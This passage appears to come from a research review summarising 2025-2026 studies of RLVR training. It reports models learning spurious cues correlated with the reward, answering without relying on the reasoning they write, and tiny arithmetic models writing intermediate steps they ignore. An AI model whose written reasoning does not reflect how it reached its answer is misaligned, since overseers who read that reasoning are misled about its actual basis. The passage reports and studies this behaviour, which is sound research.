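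In a separate experiment, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Of Chains and Gains*, used RLVR to train models to rate image quality. They added text that was correlated with human ratings, and the models learned to use it even when its meaning had nothing to do with quality. Copies trained with the same text but no correlation did not learn to use it, which rules out the presence of the text alone as the cause.

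### Skipping the written reasoning

A reward for the final answer also doesn't require the answer to follow from the model's written reasoning. Li and colleagues tested this by replacing a model's reasoning about one image with its reasoning about another. For the original 7-billion-parameter model, the correlation between its ratings and human ones fell from 0.60 to 0.05. After RLVR with one kind of reward, the correlation fell only from 0.89 to 0.81, so the model's ratings depended much less on what it wrote. For a 32-billion-parameter version trained the same way, the correlation fell from 0.82 to 0.39, so that model still depended on its reasoning. A model that bypasses its written reasoning isn't necessarily using a spurious feature here, because it can judge the image directly.

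*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) trained copies of its models to answer immediately. On tasks where the written reasoning did little to influence or support the answer, the copies' scores differed from the reasoning models' by about 5 points on average. The gap was 18 points on the other tasks.

In *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026) use a synthetic task to show how training can produce this behavior. They trained tiny models from scratch on arithmetic with one intermediate step, where numbers wrap around at 97. For example, 2 × 9 − 19 becomes 18 − 19, which gives 96. They corrupted some of the numbers in the prompts and intermediate steps but left the final answers correct.

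When the intermediate steps contained few errors, the models used them to calculate the answer. Above a certain error rate, the models calculated the answer directly from the prompt, and changing the intermediate step had little effect on the answer. They still wrote the step because the training examples included one. Wang and colleagues think the models use the intermediate step at low error rates because it leaves only one operation to perform. The experiment used ordinary next-word training and random errors instead of a planted cue, so it shows a possible mechanism but doesn't measure how often large models answer without using the steps they write.

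RLVR can also have the opposite effect and reduce reliance on spurious features. In *Correlation or Causation* (2025), a measure of this reliance fell from 39% to about 17% during 2,000 steps of RLVR in models that had already had SFT, while their answers came to depend more on their reasoning. Both effects are possible because the reward discourages reliance on a spurious feature only if it leads to wrong answers on the training problems.
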